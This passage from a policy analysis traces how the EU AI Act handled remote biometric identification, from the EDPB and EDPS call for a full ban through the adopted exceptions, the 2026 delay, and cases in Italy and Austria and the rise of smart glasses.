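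Read literally, the main ban also covers a passport gate, because the gate uses software to recognise a face and most transport infrastructure counts as publicly accessible under the Commission's definition. The same reading would prohibit unlocking a phone with one's face on a park bench, which the two bodies can hardly have intended. Their reasons all concern remote identification and do not fit a one-to-one check in which the traveller takes part. Lareo also said that the EDPS was not opposed to "any or all types of biometrics".

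The better reading is therefore that the ban did not cover verification, but a law needs clearer wording. The wording also covers some uses to which most of the reasons for the ban do not apply. For example, an airline might let enrolled passengers board by face and compare each of them with everyone on the flight's list, which is identification. Gross put this kind of closed-group identification in the lowest risk category, along with verification.

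### The Council and the Parliament

The member states agreed their position on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) excluded passport gates by redefining RBI as identifying people "without their active involvement". A recital also excluded verification and systems that only control access to a service, a device or premises. Under another recital, border control areas were not publicly accessible spaces. This exempted more than the gates, since police could scan everyone in the border hall without triggering the ban.

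The Council also widened the exceptions. A threat no longer had to be imminent, and it could be to health or critical infrastructure as well as to life and safety. The police can expect such a threat to last for months, which makes the EDPS's worry about continuous use more plausible. The police could also have others operate RBI on their behalf, as a Council compromise text (2021) had suggested the year before. The Council excluded national security from the AI Act entirely.

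Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister, spoke of "a delicate balance" in the Council of the EU's press release (2022). The member states' ambassadors had unanimously agreed to send the text to ministers, but European Digital Rights' guide *Remote biometric identification* says that Germany dissented from the position on RBI and that Austria reportedly did too.

The Parliament, by contrast, adopted a version in June 2023 that banned live RBI in publicly accessible spaces for everyone, without exceptions. It allowed only law enforcement to search recorded footage, with judicial authorisation and where strictly necessary for a targeted search connected with a specific serious crime that had already taken place. Pop's *Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Age of AI* describes the adoption of this version as the last step before final negotiations.

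| | Commission, April 2021 | EDPB and EDPS, June 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live RBI by police | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned | Banned, with wider exceptions | Banned |
| Live RBI by private operators | High-risk | Banned | High-risk | Banned |
| RBI on recorded footage | High-risk | Banned | High-risk | Banned, except for authorised police searches |
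| Verification | Not RBI | Unclear from the wording | Expressly excluded | Expressly excluded |

The Parliament also banned biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education. Its position was much closer to the Joint Opinion than the Council's was. However, the Parliament's exception for recorded footage could still let the police identify people who had attended a protest if a serious crime took place there.

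The EDPS made its last call for a ban in October 2023, during the final stage of the negotiations. In a press release of 24 October on its Opinion 44/2023, it repeated that the AI Act should prohibit automated recognition of human features in public spaces and the categorisation of people by their biometric features, citing their intrusiveness and impact on human dignity. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted EDPS opinion on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the Opinion also criticised exceptions that the Council and the Parliament had proposed, because they could "jeopardise the implementation of the safeguards".

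Most of the press release concerned the EDPS's future job supervising AI in the EU institutions. The EDPS asked for more money and staff, a vote on the management board of the planned AI Office, and a right for people affected by AI systems to complain to an authority. The release contained no new answer to the kidnapping case and no indication of which exceptions the EDPS would find least harmful if lawmakers insisted on some.

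## What the AI Act adopted and how it has worked, 2024 to 2026

The Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, after three days of negotiation. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* notes that the deal departed from the full ban on real-time biometric surveillance that the Parliament had supported in June. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act prohibits more practices than the Commission had proposed, and *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter, credits the EDPS and the EDPB, among others, with an important role in protecting fundamental rights. On RBI, however, the Act is much closer to the Commission's proposal than to the ban the two bodies had asked for.

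### Live identification by the police

Article 5(1)(h), which RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* reprints, bans the police from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack;
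- to find or identify a suspect in an offence listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

The exception for suspects is narrower than the one proposed in 2021. Annex II lists 16 offences instead of 32, leaving out fraud and product piracy, and the sentence threshold is higher than the three years first proposed. This only somewhat weakens the EDPS's argument that there would always be enough suspects to justify continuous scanning, because the list still includes murder, drug trafficking and armed robbery. The other two exceptions became wider. The police may now look for missing adults as well as children, and a terrorist threat need only be foreseeable, a condition that a capital city could meet for years.

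Police cannot use these exceptions to the ban until their country passes a law that specifies which purposes and offences it covers. They must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in a non-public section of an EU database.

Each use needs prior authorisation from a judicial or independent administrative authority. The authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and limited to what is strictly necessary in time, place and the people covered. In an urgent case the police can start first but must request authorisation within 24 hours, a deadline that was not in the 2021 proposal. If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

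Article 5(2) allows the police to use the system only to confirm the identity of "the specifically targeted individual". This limits the watchlist, but the system still has to process the face of everyone who walks past. The EDPS's objection to scanning many people to find a few therefore applies to every authorised use.

The police must notify two national authorities of each use, and the Commission publishes annual figures based on those authorities' reports. The reports must include the number of authorisation decisions and their outcome, which will show how often judges refuse. Article 5 does not require the reports to say how many faces the police scanned or whether they found the person, although assessing proportionality requires both.

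Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains that, unlike most of the Act's other prohibitions, which rest on the internal market article of the EU treaties, the ban rests on the data protection article. Denmark and Ireland have treaty opt-outs in this area. Under the Act's recitals, the ban does not bind Denmark, and it binds Ireland only where Ireland takes part in the underlying EU rules on police and judicial cooperation.

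The 2021 proposal left open how long a "significant delay" was, as the EDPB and the EDPS complained. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat a delay as significant at least when the person is likely to have left the place where the camera captured them. This fits the Commission's view that live searches need stricter treatment because officers can act on a match at once. But it also allows the police to wait until a march has dispersed and search the footage that evening without breaching the ban. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could draw the line elsewhere.

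### Recorded footage, private operators and national security

Annex III classes RBI as high-risk, regardless of who uses it or whether the search is live or retrospective. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test their data and allow for human oversight. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate. The Act excludes verification from RBI, which resolves the doubt the Joint Opinion's wording left about passport gates.

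Article 26(10), set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, adds rules for police use of remote biometric identification systems to search recorded material. When the police search for a person suspected or convicted of an offence, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. Each search must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. The police must record each search in the case file and report their use of these systems every year. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person.

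An exception weakens these rules. The police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", provided that they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This is probably the most common reason for such a search, as when an investigator has a picture of an unknown robber. The Parliament had wanted to require judicial authorisation and limit searches to serious crimes that had already taken place. The final text allows initial identification for any offence, so the police could search the footage of a protest for someone who had damaged a parked car.

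Recital 95, however, as reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, says that retrospective RBI searches should be targeted and limited to a closed set of lawfully acquired footage, and should not be used to get around the limits on live use. Recitals guide interpretation but impose no duties of their own, so the recital's effect depends largely on how strictly courts read "targeted".

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. This exclusion is in Article 2(3) of the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in full in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It covers police forces as well as intelligence services when they use a system only for national security. EU data protection law has largely the same exclusion, so a person scanned for these purposes has to rely on the national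 constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

### The demands and the outcome

| What the EDPB and the EDPS wanted to ban | What the AI Act does | Result | Other law that still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live RBI by police | Bans it, with three exceptions that need a national law | Partly met | The Charter |
| RBI on recorded footage | Allows it as high-risk, with conditions for police | Refused | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 10; GDPR, Article 9 |
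| RBI by private operators | Allows it as high-risk | Refused | GDPR, Article 9 |
| Large-scale identification online | Bans building face databases by untargeted scraping | Partly met | GDPR, Article 9; Law Enforcement Directive, Article 10 |
| Biometric categorisation on any ground of discrimination | Bans inferring some sensitive traits | Partly met | Data protection and equality law |
| Emotion inference, except for health or research | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly met | Data protection law |

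The scraping ban covers AI systems that "create or expand" face databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. This removes the usual source of images for services that identify strangers from their photographs. But the ban does not cover a police officer who searches a database that somebody else has already scraped, or a company that builds one from pictures it obtained in another way. Both would still have to comply with data protection law, which the two bodies had thought such services would breach anyway.

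The Act bans software that uses biometric data to infer someone's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban omits sex, age and disability, which are also on the Charter's list of discrimination grounds. It does not cover labelling lawfully acquired datasets or categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Police and border guards may also use emotion recognition, subject to the rules for high-risk systems, although the Parliament had voted to ban them from doing so.

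The refusal to extend the ban to recorded footage is a bigger setback for the EDPS than the refusal to cover private operators, who are still subject to the GDPR's general prohibition. A national parliament can authorise searches of recorded footage under the Law Enforcement Directive, so Article 26(10) of the AI Act was the main new protection.

### The delay of 2026

That protection does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 26(10). For systems in Annex III, which include RBI, it moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It left the rules on live police use unchanged.

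The legislators justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late. That is a reasonable argument for giving developers more time to test and document their systems, but a poor one for postponing Article 26(10), because police do not need a technical standard to ask a judge for permission.

Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), high-risk systems in service before the new date have to comply with the duties for such systems only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private operators have no such deadline. A recital extends the exemption to new units of an existing model, so a supermarket could install one in 2031 without taking on those duties, as long as the developer had not significantly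 changed the design.

Since February 2025, Article 5(2) has required an impact assessment for live police use of remote biometric identification, but Article 27, which sets out what the assessment must contain, is among the postponed provisions. The police presumably still have to carry one out, since the legislators did not change Article 5(2).

The EDPB and the EDPS had delivered a joint opinion on the amendments on 20 January 2026.

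### The EDPS as supervisor of AI in the EU institutions

The Act made the EDPS the market surveillance authority for AI systems that EU institutions and agencies use, so it checks whether those systems comply and can take action against those that don't. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for some systems built on general-purpose models, but left those of the EU institutions with the EDPS. The EDPS may also set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment where institutions can test new systems.

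Under Article 100, the EDPS can fine an EU body up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches. Under the data protection regulation, it can fine at most €50,000 per infringement. A private company risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a prohibited practice. The Act included the right to complain to the supervising authority that the EDPS had requested in October 2023, but it did not give the EDPS a vote in its governance. The EDPS takes part as an observer in the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate.

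About a year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of them. That includes the EDPS, whose finding against using biometrics to record staff hours was made under data protection law and predates the Act.

The largest biometric systems the EDPS supervises are the EU's border and migration databases. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, AI components of those databases that are in service before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply. Until then, the EDPS will have to supervise them mainly with the powers it had before the Act.

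### Italy's move to live recognition

Italy was the first real test of the national law requirement. Its data protection authority had blocked a live facial recognition system called SARI Real Time in 2021. Biometric Update's *Real-time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority* reports that the authority accepted that the system would immediately delete images of people who were not suspects, but objected that scanning everyone might still turn the surveillance of certain individuals into universal surveillance. This objection is close to the EDPS's argument. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Italy* (2026) reports that Italian police still used SARI only on recorded images in June 2026.

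A system at Rome's Olympic Stadium had meanwhile operated from 2021 to 2025 without a legal basis, according to the investigative outlet IrpiMedia. If a crime occurred, it could compare one face with those of all the spectators. In a 2014 test there, a company reportedly scanned 22,000 fans to identify five people of interest. The interior minister told the Senate in March 2025 that the stadium system complied with privacy law, but the data protection authority objected under existing law little more than two months later, and the ministry suspended the system.

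On 24 June 2026, the Italian government sent parliament a draft decree on police use of AI (Camera dei Deputati, *Atto del Governo n. 418*, 2026). A month later, Magenta (2026) reported in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* a Commission spokesperson's warning that using AI to monitor citizens "breaks the rules". The cabinet approved the decree's final text on 4 August.

Cimmarusti (2026), in *Facial recognition: the Government's decree is delayed*, describes the decree's rules for preventive use. The police may scan a public place live to prevent specific threats, or to search for missing persons and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They must compare faces with a database made specifically for that purpose. A public prosecutor authorises the scanning for up to fifteen days and can extend it by another fifteen. The authorisation must define the area and name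 the people sought. In criminal investigations, a judge decides whether to authorise the scanning, according to *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026) by the consultancy noze.

Whether a prosecutor is independent enough is open to dispute. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Real-time facial recognition* reports that a parliamentary committee had proposed the broader term "magistrate". Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so they fit the AI Act's term "judicial authority". But in 2021 the Court of Justice held, in an Estonian case about telephone records, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation and may bring the charges is not independent enough to authorise access to the data. The comparison is imperfect because in preventive cases there may not yet be an investigation to direct.

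The decree's rule on deletion is a clearer problem. It requires the police to delete what they collected without valid authorisation, except for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The AI Act's rule for a refused authorisation has no such exception. The data protection authority had asked the government to define the excepted cases by law, but Cimmarusti reports that the government did not.

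The authority had more success with stadiums. It objected that automatic biometric processing of everyone in a venue did not fit Article 26(10), which allows targeted searches. According to noze, the final version has cameras record without biometric processing, lets the police run face recognition only after a confirmed offence, and requires the images to be deleted after seven days unless an investigation is open. Article 26(10) therefore changed Italian law more than a year before it applies. This is evidence against the EDPS's fear that conditions would be meaningless in practice, though it took an assertive national authority to enforce them.

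*Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported on 1 October that Italy had begun live use. After the cabinet approved the decree, it still had to be published in the Official Gazette, and any live use before it took effect would have been unlawful under Article 5. McConvey also reported that FRA, which published a report on RBI in policing on 30 September, is monitoring the privacy and surveillance concerns that such deployments raise. The Italian decree confirms the EDPS's prediction that exceptions would lead governments to build permanent systems, but it does not yet show that the police will use them continuously.

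### The Austrian protest photograph

In March 2023 police in Vienna photographed a man at a climate protest and later compared his face with a database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped because they found no wrongdoing. The man learned of the search only when he asked for his data. The Austrian data protection authority has since ruled the search unlawful, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, published in July 2026 by epicenter.works, the digital rights group that filed the complaint.

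The police had relied on a provision of the Security Police Act that permits comparing identification data. Parliament had written it for fingerprint records, and it does not mention face recognition. The authority accepted the group's argument that the Law Enforcement Directive requires a more specific law, with safeguards in the law itself and not only in internal police procedures. The group concludes that every search since 2020 that relied on this provision lacked a valid basis. That follows from the authority's reasoning, although the ruling decided only one man's complaint.

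The EDPB and the EDPS anticipated this situation in 2021, when they objected that banning only live RBI would leave protesters identifiable afterwards. The case also shows how hard such a search is to notice. However, the authority needed no new prohibition to find the search unlawful, because it objected to the missing legal basis. The Austrian parliament could therefore permit the same search by passing a more precise law.

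Article 26(10) might not have prevented it either. If the police had facts linking the man in the photograph to an offence, the search could count as the initial identification of a potential suspect, which needs no authorisation. Because the system has been in use since 2020, the police may also have until August 2030 to comply.

The same group describes an Austrian who spent two months in prison after being wrongly identified by face recognition software as the head of a criminal organisation. The Act forbids the police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, but this helps only if the officers who review the match are willing to doubt it.

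### Smart glasses

On 13 October 2026 the EDPB adopted a *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). It warns that people can hardly tell such glasses from ordinary ones, and that using them with face or voice recognition poses a high risk to rights and freedoms in public spaces. It also says that people may change their behaviour and act less spontaneously because they feel watched, an argument Wiewiórowski made about street cameras in 2020. The EDPB presents this effect as a possibility and does not measure it.

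Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR fully covers people who use smart glasses to identify strangers for personal reasons. The AI Act's ban on live RBI covers only law enforcement, and its duties for users of high-risk systems do not apply to someone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. The GDPR likewise exempts purely personal or household activities. The EDPB reads that exemption narrowly, and a wearer who posts footage on a public account loses it, but someone who only looks up a stranger's name on a train might claim it.

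The companies behind the glasses have no such exemption. The EDPB writes that a manufacturer or app provider may be responsible under the GDPR when its software analyses the people in view, and that it cannot leave the duty to inform them to the wearer. To name strangers, a provider would also need a database of faces, and the AI Act prohibits the easiest way of building one. The general ban proposed in 2021 would have applied "in any context" and so covered the wearer as well, though it would probably have been hard to enforce against wearers.
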